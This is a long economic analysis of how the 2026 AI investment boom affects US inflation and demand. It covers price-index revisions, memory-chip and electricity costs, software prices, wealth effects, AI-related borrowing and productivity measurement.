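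The BEA had already revised its estimate of spending on investment fees that year without changing its method. In June, it cut its estimate of first-quarter consumer spending. It said financial services and insurance were among the main reasons, and that investment advice made up the largest part of the revision to that category. New survey data had shown that households spent less on investment advice than the BEA had assumed.

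### Changing the method while inflation is high

The changes lowered measured inflation at a politically awkward time. Core inflation had been above the Fed's target since March 2021, and President Trump was demanding lower interest rates. Less than a year before the BEA announced the changes, he had fired the head of the BLS after a weak jobs report. Axios called the changes "entirely defensible on technical grounds" but thought the timing would encourage conspiracy theories. Some people suspected that the BEA wanted to help Kevin Warsh, the new Fed chair. The asset manager Fisher Investments dismissed this as far-fetched and argued that the index had serious faults that needed fixing.

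Most of the evidence supports Fisher Investments. The BEA described the changes three months in advance, as part of an update it makes every year. The change to legal services raises current inflation, and Wells Fargo's economists calculate that the new methods would have made core inflation 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points higher in early 2024. Even after the revision, inflation remained about a percentage point above target, so the update did not remove the case for higher interest rates.

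When inflation is too high, economists naturally look for errors that overstate it and may overlook those that understate it. A statistical agency could then make a series of justified corrections and still end up with an index that is too low. Vikas Patel of Employ America, a liberal think tank, urged the BEA to examine categories that have similar problems but were not part of the update. He also asked it to be more open about the timing of changes, the weights and the revisions to past data.

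The BEA does not plan to publish the weights for its new software and legal indexes, according to Wells Fargo's economists. The monthly producer price report will also no longer show the price of investment advice. These changes will make it slightly harder for outside economists to predict PCE inflation from the CPI and producer prices. Without the weights, they also cannot check how much of the software index still depends on the price of flash drives.

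## AI costs that consumers do pay

The BEA's September corrections removed some of AI's effect on measured inflation, but the boom has still raised some of the prices households pay. Data centres compete with households for memory chips and electricity, and software firms charge more for products with AI features.

### Memory chips in laptops, phones and consoles

Data centres and consumer devices use memory from the same factories, and new factories take years to build, so when data centres order more, device makers have to pay more. Yang's *Is AI making US inflation worse?* reports that some memory prices have risen more than tenfold since early 2025. An 8-gigabyte module for an ordinary computer cost about $148 in July 2026, up from $35 a year earlier, according to ifeng's *Goldman: AI could set off US inflation* (2026).

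The effect on a device's price depends on how much memory the device contains. Suppose a $1,000 laptop contains $60 of memory. If the price of memory quadruples, the laptop costs $180 more to make, and a manufacturer that passes on the full amount raises the laptop's price by 18%.

The increase took more than a year to reach many shoppers. In May 2026, David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management said that manufacturers were passing on only some of their extra costs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman: AI will save the economy someday*). In June, Apple raised MacBook and iPad prices by 17% to 25%, and Microsoft later announced higher Xbox prices from August (Hoenig, 2026, *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns*). Nintendo also blamed memory and storage costs when it announced a higher price for the Switch 2.

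These increases were still reaching consumers in the autumn. US consumer prices for computers and peripherals rose at an annual rate of 25% in the three months to October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026). That is a rise of about 6% over the three months. Smartphone prices rose by the most on record in October, but Apple launched a new phone that month, so part of the jump may reflect the difficulty of comparing old and new models.

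Statisticians adjust computer prices for quality but not software prices, so index error is probably a smaller problem for computers. The delay between changes in memory prices and changes in shop prices matters more. If it lasts several months or longer, devices could keep getting more expensive for part of 2027 even if memory prices stop rising.

### Data centres and power bills

Grid operators generally use the cheapest available power stations first. When data centres add to demand, operators have to use more expensive ones, which raises the wholesale price of electricity. Large data centres may also need new power lines and equipment, and existing customers often pay part of the cost.

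*Data center boom expected to raise electricity component of PCE inflation* (Kay, Kilian and Taylor, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas) models the effect of data centres on wholesale power prices hour by hour in 22 regions of the US grid. Wholesale power makes up about half of the retail price of electricity, and electricity accounts for 1.27% of consumer spending in the PCE index. If data centres raise wholesale prices by 8%, retail prices therefore rise by about 4% and the PCE index by about 0.05%.

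Kay and colleagues estimate that data centres add between 0.02 and 0.05 percentage points to PCE inflation in 2026 and between 0.04 and 0.13 points in 2030. If solar and wind power grow more slowly than planned, the 2030 effect could nearly double. The range is wide partly because developers often apply to build the same data centre in several places. If every proposed data centre connected to the grid and ran at full capacity, the 2030 effect would be 1.02 points, which they consider highly implausible.

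Bills rise later than wholesale prices because local suppliers need state regulators' permission to charge more. In the model, suppliers recover the full cost within the same year, so its timing is only approximate.

Pooja Sriram of the bank Barclays told CNN, in a story carried by Madison365, that residential electricity prices rose about twice as fast in 2025 as in earlier years. In June 2026 they were 4% higher than a year before, and in October alone they rose 0.9%. Electricity does not change in quality, so these are true price increases, but it is unclear how much data centres contributed to them.

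In October, Goldman Sachs estimated that data centres' power use was adding 0.05 to 0.1 percentage points to overall inflation through household bills. At the weight Kay and colleagues give electricity, data centres would have to raise household electricity prices by 4% to 8% in a year to have that effect. Those prices rose by 4% in total in the year to June. Goldman's range therefore looks too high, unless prices would have fallen without data centres or have risen much faster since the summer.

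Core inflation leaves out household power bills but includes the prices charged by firms that use electricity. Goldman estimates that these firms' higher costs add another 0.05 to 0.1 percentage points to core inflation.

Data centres could add more to bills as their share of electricity use grows. Goldman expects that share to rise in the US from about 6% to 11% by 2030. In Ireland, where it is 23%, a report cited by Goldman found that data centres added about €360 to an ordinary household's energy bills between 2015 and 2023, according to a fuller version of Yang's article. That is roughly €45 a year.

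### AI features in software subscriptions

Software firms have raised prices while adding AI tools to existing products. In January 2025 Microsoft raised the monthly price of a personal Microsoft 365 subscription by 30%, the subscription's first increase. Adobe then raised the price of a photography plan by 50%, and in August Intuit raised the price of QuickBooks, its accounting program, by 45%.

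This case involves little delay, since a firm can change its subscription price whenever it likes. The effect on annual inflation also ends quickly. A price rise in January 2025 drops out of the 12-month rate in January 2026, even though customers still pay the higher price.

Small businesses are the main buyers of QuickBooks, so households pay for that increase only if those businesses raise their own prices. The same applies to the office packages whose prices Microsoft raised by 8% to 13% for companies in July 2026, according to the Star-Telegram's *Goldman Sachs sees new inflation pressure from AI*. Producer prices for application software, which include sales to businesses, rose by 8.5% in the year to May. That was the largest rise since the series began in 1998, according to O'Trakoun (2026) in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*.

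Of the AI costs that consumers pay, software overlaps most with errors in the price index, because the software index includes flash drives and isn't adjusted for quality. But a Microsoft subscriber who has to pay for an AI assistant they never wanted is still paying 30% more.

The weight of software in inflation measures also varies between countries. British software prices rose by a record 20% in March 2025, but this added less than 0.04 percentage points to core inflation. With the US category's weight of 1.2%, the same rise would have added 0.24 percentage points.

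### Construction wages

The evidence that data centres are raising consumer prices through construction wages is weak. In the spring of 2026, construction workers' pay was 4.3% higher than a year earlier, compared with 3.5% for all workers, according to Axios' *The messy interplay between AI, productivity and inflation*. Kelly attributed the difference to data centres, but the US government's crackdown on immigration may also have made builders scarcer.

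Goldman found no clear evidence that construction wages were accelerating in states where developers were building many data centres. It did find that higher prices for industrial metals add about 0.05 points to core inflation.

### Estimates of the total effect

In May 2026 Goldman economist Manuel Abecasis estimated that AI had added about 0.3 points to core PCE inflation over the previous year and 0.1 points to core CPI inflation, where software has far less weight. He expected the same effect over the following 12 months.

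In July his colleague Megan Peters estimated the effect on core PCE at just over 0.2 points and expected it to reach 0.5 points by year-end. She expected an average effect of about 0.1 points for Canada, Australia, Europe, the United Kingdom and Japan. The two economists made their estimates separately, so the lower figure in July does not mean that the pressure had eased.

Peters's forecast relied heavily on the faulty software category. She expected its annual price rise to peak at about 30% in November, which would add 0.36 percentage points to core inflation (1.2% × 30%). The BEA then changed the index in September.

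Goldman's October estimate was 0.45 points, rising to 0.5 at the end of 2026 and falling to 0.1 by the end of 2027. It attributed about half of the current effect to measurement error, as CNFOL's *Goldman: AI demand's effect on US inflation is meaningful but moderate* (2026) reports. The parts were:

| Source of pressure | Contribution to core PCE inflation | Overlap with index error |
|---|---|---|
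| Software and accessories | 0.2 points | Most of it, according to Goldman |
| Computers and other electronics | 0.15 points | Probably small |
| Electricity used by businesses | 0.05–0.1 points | None known |
| Industrial metals | 0.05 points | None known |

AI's real effect on core inflation is about 0.35 percentage points if about half of the software contribution is real, as producer prices suggested for early 2026, and a little over 0.2 points if Goldman is right about the error.

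Economists at CIBC, a Canadian bank, used a simpler method in *Quantifying the AI hit to US inflation* (Shenfeld and Lao, 2026). They took the contribution of computers, software and electricity to PCE inflation in May, subtracted the 1991–2019 average, and attributed the whole difference, about 0.3 percentage points, to AI. They then added an effect from stronger demand, assuming that each point on the output gap adds 0.1 points to inflation. AI spending and share-price gains raise the gap by about 1.3 points in 2026, which brings their total to roughly 0.4 points for the year.

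That total is close to Goldman's, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both banks used the same PCE software prices, and CIBC did not correct the errors in them. CIBC also attributed to AI any rise in electricity prices caused by the war or other factors.

Central banks have published narrower estimates. O'Trakoun, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, found that software and accessories added more than 0.15 percentage points to overall PCE inflation in May, and he warned about the measurement problem. Adding the Dallas estimate for electricity brings the total to about 0.2 points, excluding computers and phones.

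*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation* (Abo-Zaid, 2026) estimates that AI added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US inflation between 2007 and 2025. The estimate is based on an index that combines AI patents, investment and data-centre activity. Abo-Zaid finds that the effect has grown in recent years, but most of the period came before the present boom, so the figure cannot be used to check the banks' estimates for 2026 directly.

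### Tariffs and the energy shock

Tariffs and the war with Iran raised some of the same prices that AI did. Demand from data centres makes steel more expensive, and so do steel tariffs. Electricity bills depend on the cost of fuel as well as the number of data centres. Higher oil prices also make laptops more expensive to ship, even if the price of their memory doesn't change.

AI investment adds to demand and pushes some prices up, while expensive petrol holds others down by leaving households with less to spend on other things. Subtracting the direct effect of oil from the inflation rate does not remove this indirect effect.

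In September, Goldman estimated that tariffs were adding 2.4 percentage points to core goods inflation and that the AI-related distortion in software and accessories was adding about 1 point (Zhao, in *Goldman thinks US inflation is overstated*). Core goods make up a little under a quarter of the core PCE index, so tariffs were adding nearly 0.6 points to core inflation and the distortion about 0.2.

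Excess inflation is hard to divide among its causes. In October, Goldman estimated that tariffs and the energy shock accounted for 0.9 percentage points of excess core inflation and AI for 0.45. These add up to 1.35 points, but core inflation was only 1 point above target in August, the latest month then available. Either inflation from all other causes was below target, at about 1.65%, or Goldman counted some price increases twice.

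Missing data add to the problem. The BLS could not publish a 12-month inflation rate for October 2026 because of the gap in the CPI for October 2025 (Cameron, 2026, *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*). Economists had to rely more on monthly changes, which are more erratic.

### Relative prices and general inflation

When laptops become more expensive compared with haircuts, their relative price has risen. General inflation is a sustained rise in most prices, usually along with wages. Both raise the consumer price index, but they require different responses.

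If computers and phones make up 2% of household spending and their prices rise by 25% while other prices stay the same, the index rises by 0.5% that year. If computers and phones then stay at their new prices, they add nothing to inflation the following year. Their prices would have to rise by about 25% every year to keep adding half a percentage point.

Goldman's forecast that AI's contribution will fall to 0.1 points relies on this arithmetic. For the forecast to hold, memory and computer prices must rise much more slowly in 2027, but they do not have to fall.

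### Whether to look through the price rises

Central bankers often "look through" a relative price rise, meaning they do not raise interest rates in response. A higher rate does not increase the supply of chips, just as it does not increase the supply of oil. It also takes time to reduce spending, and Goldman expects most of AI's effect on inflation to have gone by then. High chip prices also give manufacturers a reason to expand, so supply should eventually catch up.

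Shenfeld and Lao point out that a higher rate could even do harm by delaying the investment that would later let AI reduce costs. Other borrowers might also bear most of the burden. In November, *Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described an AI boom that the Fed cannot cool, with ordinary businesses paying the bill.

But the usual argument for looking through price rises applies to temporary supply disruptions, such as a closed shipping route. AI's pressure on prices comes from demand, which is still growing. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, thinks this pressure "could be more persistent" than that from a tariff or a war (Horwich 2026, *How is AI influencing interest rates?*). In July John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said AI-driven demand was the source of inflation he was most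 focused on and could force the Fed to raise rates if it lasted (Capurro 2026, *Fed’s Williams says AI is now his main inflation concern*).

Past inflation also makes it harder to ignore another increase. Consumer prices rose by 22% in the five years to October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026*. At 2% a year they would have risen by about 10%. David Mericle of Goldman Sachs thought Fed officials felt they had played down different causes of high inflation for too long and had little patience left. Each cause may be temporary, but if new ones keep appearing before earlier ones fade, households may come to expect high inflation and ask for higher wages.

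So far there is little sign that AI is causing general inflation. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September describe longer-term inflation expectations as stable and consistent with the 2% target. Goldman found that US labour costs per unit of output were growing at close to their pre-pandemic rate. They would probably be rising faster if AI were already pushing up prices generally.

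Austan Goolsbee, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, is more worried. In November he said that the AI boom could overheat the economy and was indirectly raising the price of services, according to CBS News' *AI is fueling "disturbingly high" inflation, Chicago Fed president says*. In October he had argued that overheating is harder to reverse once it takes hold, as JRJ's *The AI investment boom is adding to inflation* (2026) reports. Many services use little memory or electricity, so shortages of either would not easily explain a broad rise in service prices.

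EconoTimes' *U.S. October CPI Beats Forecasts as Electricity Prices Rise 0.9%* (2026) reports that core consumer prices rose by 0.3% in each of the three months to October. That is about 3.7% a year. Goldman estimated in May that AI's direct effects add only about 0.1 percentage points to core CPI inflation, too little to explain most of that pace. The pace could reflect the overheating that Goolsbee fears, but it could also reflect firms passing on the cost of oil and tariffs.

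## Share prices, borrowing and the strength of demand

If the American economy is overheating, as Goolsbee fears, data-centre spending alone is unlikely to be the cause, because so much of the equipment is imported. The boom also adds to demand by making shareholders richer, and AI firms now borrow to invest more than their cash flow would allow. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) simulates the boom with FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's large model of the American economy. In the simulation, the data-centre buildout alone has raised GDP by about 0.3%. Adding the rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6% and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Furman stresses that these results come from only one model, and they exclude any gain in productivity.

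### How share prices affect spending

When the value of people's assets rises, they tend to spend more, which economists call the wealth effect. They feel richer, can borrow more easily and have less need to save. The basic calculation is:

extra consumption per year = change in wealth × share of it spent

If a household's shares gain $10,000 and it spends 3 cents of each extra dollar, its spending rises by $300 a year.

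Estimates of how much households spend from each extra dollar of wealth differ by a factor of about three. *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending* (Beach, Gamber and Moran, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff note, estimates 2.7 cents for all household wealth since 2012, but just over 1 cent for shares. McKay, the Minneapolis Fed economist, uses about 3 cents for shares, which he told Horwich would add between 0.5% and 1% of GDP to consumption each year. In *With the rise of generative artificial intelligence, digital investment is contributing more* (2026), INSEE, France's national statistics office, estimates about 1 cent for American households' financial wealth.

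Household shareholdings are now so large that this disagreement matters. *AI wealth effect* (Peck and Phillips, 2026) reports that they rose from $63 trillion to $74 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. If households spend 1 cent a year of each dollar gained, consumption rises by $110 billion a year, or about 0.5%. If they spend 3 cents, it rises by $330 billion, or about 1.5%.

The lower estimates are probably closer for a stock market boom, because most of the gains go to people who spend little of them. Beach and colleagues find that the top fifth of households by income spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, while everyone else spends 7.5 cents. The top fifth own about 71% of all wealth, according to the Dallas Fed, which gives an average close to the 2.7 cents that the staff note estimates directly:

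0.71 × 0.8 + 0.29 × 7.5 = 2.7 cents

Shares are more concentrated, with the richest tenth of households owning almost 90% of them. If about 90% of a share-price gain goes to people who spend 0.8 cents per dollar gained, average spending falls to about 1.5 cents per dollar.

### AI firms' part in the gains

Aldasoro and colleagues found that AI firms' share of the US stock market rose from 24% in 2022 to 40% in 2025. The market also grew, with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gaining about 80% between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. If the whole market grew at that rate, AI firms roughly tripled in value, other firms gained about 42%, and AI firms accounted for about 60% of the total increase.

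That 60% is only a rough guide to how much of the new wealth is due to AI. The BIS economists' online annex defines AI firms as 298 listed companies around the world, whose share prices also reflect their other business. But hopes for AI may have raised the share prices of companies not on the list, such as power suppliers.

### If household wealth stopped growing

In August 2026, the economics blog Econbrowser estimated that US GDP growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower if household wealth, adjusted for inflation, did not grow in 2026. Wealth had grown by 5% in 2025, when consumption rose by about 2%. *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, by the Bank of France economists Bigot and Espic (2026), attributes about half of that rise in consumption to wealth. Without any growth in wealth, consumption growth would therefore be about one percentage point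 lower, and consumption makes up nearly 70% of GDP.

The result is consistent with households spending 2.7 cents of each additional dollar of wealth. Household wealth was $181.6 trillion in the third quarter of 2025 (Calculated Risk, 2026, *Fed's Flow of Funds*). A 5% increase is about $9.1 trillion, and 2.7% of that is $245 billion, or 1.1% of consumption. At 1 cent per dollar, the loss would be about 0.4 points of consumption growth and less than 0.3 points of GDP growth.

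The calculation depends on several other assumptions:

- Wealth affected consumption in 2025 as it did between 1990 and 2019, the period Bigot and Espic used for their model.
- Households adjust their spending within the year. In INSEE's model, consumption closes only 6% of the gap to its long-run level each quarter, or about a fifth in a year, apart from a small immediate response.
- All the lost consumption would have been American output. If a tenth of it would have been imports, the loss to GDP growth would be about 0.6 points instead of 0.67.
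- Nothing else changes. In particular, the Federal Reserve does not cut interest rates to support spending.

Economists also disagree about how much wealth has added to consumption growth. INSEE used a similar type of model and the same sample period as Bigot and Espic of the Bank of France, but found that financial wealth added only 0.2 points in 2025. INSEE thinks even that may be too high, because the gains went mainly to the very well-off. However, its model explains only 1.7 points of the 2.6% growth in its data, so wealth may account for some of the rest. Krishna Guha of Evercore ISI sides with Bigot and Espic and attributes half of consumption growth in 2026 to wealth.

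Econbrowser estimated that a fall of only 7% in the S&P 500 between June and December would be enough to stop wealth growing. The index was up 11.8% for the year by the end of September, but it then fell sharply, and households lost about $3 trillion in a single week around the start of November. Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026) estimates that such a loss lowers consumption by about $80 billion, or 0.4%.

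This would slow the economy but not put it into recession, since consumption had grown by 2.5% over the year to the third quarter. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) adds that a disorderly fall in markets would reduce spending by creating uncertainty, an effect this calculation leaves out. It forecasts that lower AI investment would have only a small direct effect on GDP, because imports would fall too. A larger share of consumer spending than of AI investment goes to domestic production, so a fall in consumption would do more damage to American output.

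### Why strong consumption is easy to misread

Consumption figures show how much households spend, but not why. Strong growth in spending usually suggests that employment and wages are rising, and both tend to change slowly. Any part of that growth that depends on share prices can fade within months, even if employment does not fall.

Income statistics do not show this dependence, because the BEA does not count capital gains as income. When a shareholder spends a gain, consumption rises but recorded income does not, so the saving rate falls. Horwich reported in August that the rate was near a historic low. But a low rate can reflect hardship as well as confidence, because it also falls when poorer households draw on their savings to cope with higher prices. Peck and Phillips report that this was happening too.

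Bank records from JPMorgan Chase provide a little more evidence. The share of people who withdraw more from their investment accounts than they pay in has doubled since 2019. People over 65 with higher incomes lead the increase, which fits the wealth effect, although an ageing population would also make more withdrawals.

Economists disagree about whether total consumption has come to depend more on the rich. *Tracking the K‑Shaped Economy*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, finds that households earning more than $125,000 a year have driven the growth in retail spending since 2023. In a related post, Chakrabarti (2026) asks how far a fall in markets would reduce that spending, given the importance of financial assets. Pantheon Macroeconomics (2026), by contrast, finds that the top fifth's share of consumption has stayed at about 40% for 25 years and had no connection with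 growth in 2025. The Dallas Fed puts the top fifth's share at 57%, up from 53% in the 1990s. These two estimates of the share are 17 points apart, so they cannot settle whether it has recently moved by a point or two.

The same rise in share prices matters less in Europe. Shares make up nearly 40% of gross household wealth in the United States but only 15% in France, where many are stakes in unlisted businesses. Central banks therefore cannot use American estimates to judge how the AI boom affects European consumers.

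### From cash flow to debt

Large technology companies used to pay for most of their investment out of profits. AI investment has outgrown those profits, so they have turned to borrowing. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, AI firms issued $79 billion of bonds in 2023 and $243 billion in 2025. Their share of all bonds issued by non-financial companies rose from about 4% to 8%.

They also use private credit, meaning loans that investment funds negotiate directly with borrowers and usually hold until repayment. These loans to AI-related firms grew from almost nothing in 2016 to $200 billion in 2025, or 8% of all private credit loans.

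By late October 2026, big cloud-computing companies and data-centre developers had issued nearly $368 billion of bonds that year, more than six times as much as a year earlier, according to JRJ's *AI financing boom sweeps the global bond market* (2026). They accounted for about a third of the increase in bond issuance worldwide.

Adding the debt to AI investment when estimating demand would count the same spending twice, because the debt pays for that investment. Borrowing matters because it lets companies invest more than their cash flow. A company with $100 billion of cash flow can invest $150 billion this year by borrowing the other $50 billion, and it can keep investing when its profits disappoint. Some of the extra demand comes at the expense of other borrowers, who have to offer higher interest rates to compete for the same savings.

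### Whether higher interest rates would slow AI investment

So far, higher rates have had little visible effect on AI investment. In October 2025 Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said he did not think data-centre spending was "especially interest-sensitive", as Fortune (2025) reported. Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, said in June 2026 that borrowing costs did not seem to be discouraging business investment, according to Quartz (2026). Apollo's *Fed Fighting FOMO* (2026) notes that forecasts of AI investment in 2027 kept rising even as rates rose. Apollo, a large private lender, has an interest in the boom continuing, but it is citing other people's forecasts.

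Expected profits are a good reason for this insensitivity. The Bank of Italy economists estimate that a fully rented rack of AI chips, which costs about $4.5 million, earns back its cost in roughly a year. An interest rate one percentage point higher would add $45,000 a year to the cost of financing it. Interest therefore hardly affects the decision to buy while rents stay that high, but a fall in rents would affect it far more.

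Growing debt could change this. Econbrowser's *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates* (2026) argues that AI investment withstood the rate rises of 2022 and 2023 partly because firms were spending their own cash. Now that firms need bond investors, a project has to earn more than the market rate plus a risk premium.

How directly the policy rate affects borrowers depends on the type of debt. Most of the bonds that the largest companies issued in 2025 run for more than five years, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), and a later rate rise does not increase the interest on a fixed-rate bond. Private credit is more exposed. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) measures the interest on these loans as a margin over a short-term market rate, which closely follows the Fed's. The average margin for AI firms is 6.2 percentage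 points. But if all $200 billion of these loans repriced after a one-point rise, borrowers would pay only $2 billion more a year. That is small compared with the more than $1 trillion that the five largest technology firms are investing over 2025 and 2026.

Bonds offer no such protection to projects that firms have yet to finance. *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects nearly $3 trillion of AI infrastructure investment worldwide through 2028, about $1.5 trillion of which will need outside funding. The cost of that funding will depend mostly on long-term bond yields, which the Fed influences but does not set. In August, investors were already withdrawing more of their initial orders for new bonds, according to JRJ's *Tech giants' flood of financing keeps setting records* (2026).

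On balance, the evidence suggests that AI investment is still not very sensitive to the policy rate but is becoming more so, especially among developers with weaker credit. Higher rates may affect the boom more through share prices. When share prices fall, raising money becomes more expensive for AI firms and households spend less.

### Debt that official statistics miss

Investment in a data centre appears in GDP however its owner pays for it. Finding out who lent the money is much harder. Private loans have no public market price, and the BIS economists had to take their figures from PitchBook, a commercial database. PitchBook's AI category covers companies it labels as artificial intelligence, "big data" or cloud technology. This group differs from the 298 listed companies used for the stock market figure.

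Some of the borrowing does not appear as debt in technology companies' accounts. In a common arrangement, a separate company builds the data centre and borrows from private credit funds. The technology company owns a minority stake and signs a long lease, and its rent repays the loan. BIS calls this "shadow borrowing". An analyst who looked only at the technology company's balance sheet would underestimate how much the company has committed to pay.

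Estimates of total borrowing vary accordingly. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) also cites a Federal Reserve measure of more than $680 billion. Even that figure leaves out one type of private placement, in which a company sells debt directly to selected investors. The Bank of England puts the largest cloud companies' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, but that includes commitments such as leases as well as debt.

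Pablo Hernández de Cos, the head of the BIS, has called much of the funding "opaque and interconnected", according to Reuters' *AI boom poses new financial stability risks, BIS head says*. The average private credit fund has only about 5% of its loans in AI, so most funds could absorb losses there. But some funds are more exposed than average, and a central bank that cannot identify the most exposed ones cannot tell how quickly lending and the investment it pays for would shrink if AI revenues fell short.

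## Productivity, jobs and the benchmarks nobody can observe

AI spending, rising share prices and borrowing add to demand. Whether this causes lasting inflation depends on how much the economy can produce. Economists can only estimate this potential output and the natural rates of unemployment (u*) and interest (r*), and an investment boom affects much of the evidence they use.

### How economists estimate the benchmarks

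A common way to estimate potential output is to multiply the hours people would work if unemployment were at u* by trend output per hour. The trend is the least reliable part, because someone has to judge how much of a recent change in output per hour will last. The simplest method is to draw a smooth line through past figures.

Suppose output grows by 2 points a year for three years, from 100 to 106, and then by 3 points a year during two years of heavy data-centre construction, to 112. A straight line fitted to those six figures ends at 111.4, so the estimated output gap is about 0.5%. If the extra growth was only temporary demand, potential output is 110 and the true gap is 1.8%. The estimate is too low because it counts most of the temporary demand as capacity. If the extra growth was all new capacity, potential output is 112 and there is no gap, so the same estimate indicates overheating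 when there is none.

Economists infer u* from wages and prices. If inflation rises while unemployment is 4.5%, they conclude that u* is above 4.5%. Similarly, if spending keeps outrunning potential output at a real interest rate of 1%, they conclude that r* is above 1%. An error in potential output therefore leads to an error in r*. In 2026, tariffs, oil and memory chips also raised inflation, and a model that omits them will overestimate u*.

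These methods also assume that a given amount of slack affects inflation as it did in the past. Lenzu (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, argues that AI could change that relationship by altering how firms set prices and pass on costs.

### Estimates of AI's effect on productivity

The BIS economists' median estimate, 0.48 percentage points a year of extra growth in total factor productivity (TFP), comes from six studies published between 2023 and 2026. Four cover the United States, one the euro area and one the G7 economies. Daron Acemoglu's estimate, one of the lowest, is only 0.07% a year for a decade, according to *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2025). Over ten years, the median adds up to almost 5% and Acemoglu's estimate to 0.7%.

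Much of the spread comes from assumptions about how widely firms will use AI. A common method multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the average cost saving on that work. If AI cuts the cost of 5% of all work by 15%, productivity rises by 0.75%, or less than 0.1% a year over a decade. If it makes the same saving on a third of all work, productivity rises by 5%, or about 0.5% a year. Experiments on single tasks typically find gains of 15% to 50%, which helps in estimating the saving but not how much work AI will affect.

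The median summarizes opinions from different dates and should not be used as a forecast. Five of the six studies appeared before 2026, and AI models can now complete much longer tasks, so the older estimates may be too low. But a central bank that assumed 0.48 points when the true figure was 0.07 would overestimate potential output by about 1.2% after three years.

### What the productivity data show

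American productivity has grown faster in this decade than in the last, but no faster than its long-run average. BLS (2026) puts growth in output per hour at 2.0% a year between late 2019 and the third quarter of 2025, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.1% since 1947.

Quarterly productivity growth was erratic in 2026. The first estimate for the second quarter was an annual rate of 1.4%, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *Q2 Productivity and Costs Release* (2026). The rate for the third quarter was 3.6%, although manufacturing productivity rose only 0.3%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Growth over the year to the third quarter was an unremarkable 2.1%, according to the BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The BLS will probably raise the 3.6% figure, because it published it before the BEA raised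 its estimate of GDP growth for that quarter.

Indeed Hiring Lab interprets the gap between growth in output and growth in hours as an emerging structural shift, with AI as one possible cause. But output per hour often rises in an ordinary upswing, because firms get more from their existing staff before they hire. It also rises when workers have more equipment, even if TFP does not change. A boom in data centres, which need few staff once they open, can therefore raise labour productivity before their customers become more efficient.

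If AI were making its users more productive, the effect should appear first in the industries that can use it most. In a Federal Reserve note, Soto and colleagues sorted industries into three groups by exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group (information, finance, and professional and business services). But the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady, so the faster growth is not a sign of AI.

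BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) seems to contradict this, because it reports larger productivity gains since late 2024 in US sectors with more exposure to AI. The regression behind this result controls for each sector's initial productivity level but not for how fast its productivity was already growing, so it would produce the same result if the more exposed sectors had always grown faster.

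The clearest sign of a change is in the information sector. Its productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector includes software publishers, and AI model makers now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. If those firms' sales grow faster than their staff, the sector's productivity rises even if their customers gain nothing.

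That fact about AI firms comes from *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026). They conclude that AI has had only a small effect on total productivity so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. They finished most of the analysis in June, before the strong third quarter. In March, Goldman Sachs also found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, but it found gains of about 30% in two specific uses, as Lichtenberg reported in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (2026).

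Company executives are more positive. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 of them and found gains that varied across sectors. However, the same team reports in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026) that executives perceive larger gains than can be measured. Executives may be exaggerating, or the benefits may not yet appear in recorded sales.

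The international evidence is harder to believe. Gambacorta and colleagues compared 16 industries in 56 economies and found that industries exposed to AI grew faster in countries better prepared for it. A one-standard-deviation increase in preparedness went with a growth difference of about two percentage points between highly exposed and barely exposed industries. But they measured growth from 2022 to 2023, when generative AI had only just reached most firms. A difference that large in one year probably has other causes, such as an uneven recovery from the pandemic. The bulletin uses the same approach to estimate AI's short-run effect on growth in different countries.

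### The productivity J-curve

Productivity may also be weak because firms are making investments that statisticians do not count. Before a firm gains much from AI, it has to organise its data, retrain its staff and change who does what. This takes working time, but most of it never appears in the accounts as investment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the resulting pattern a "productivity J-curve" in 2021. The BIS economists mention it only in a footnote.

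In this invented example, a firm with 100 workers spends two years reorganising:

| Year | Workers making products | Workers reorganising | Measured output | Output including reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 104 | 104 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the second year and jumps by almost 16% in the fourth. Properly counted, the firm's output is flat for three years and then rises by 4%. Even that 4% is partly misleading in the TFP figures. It is the return on 20 worker-years of reorganisation, but the accounts never recorded that work as investment, so the gain appears to have required none.

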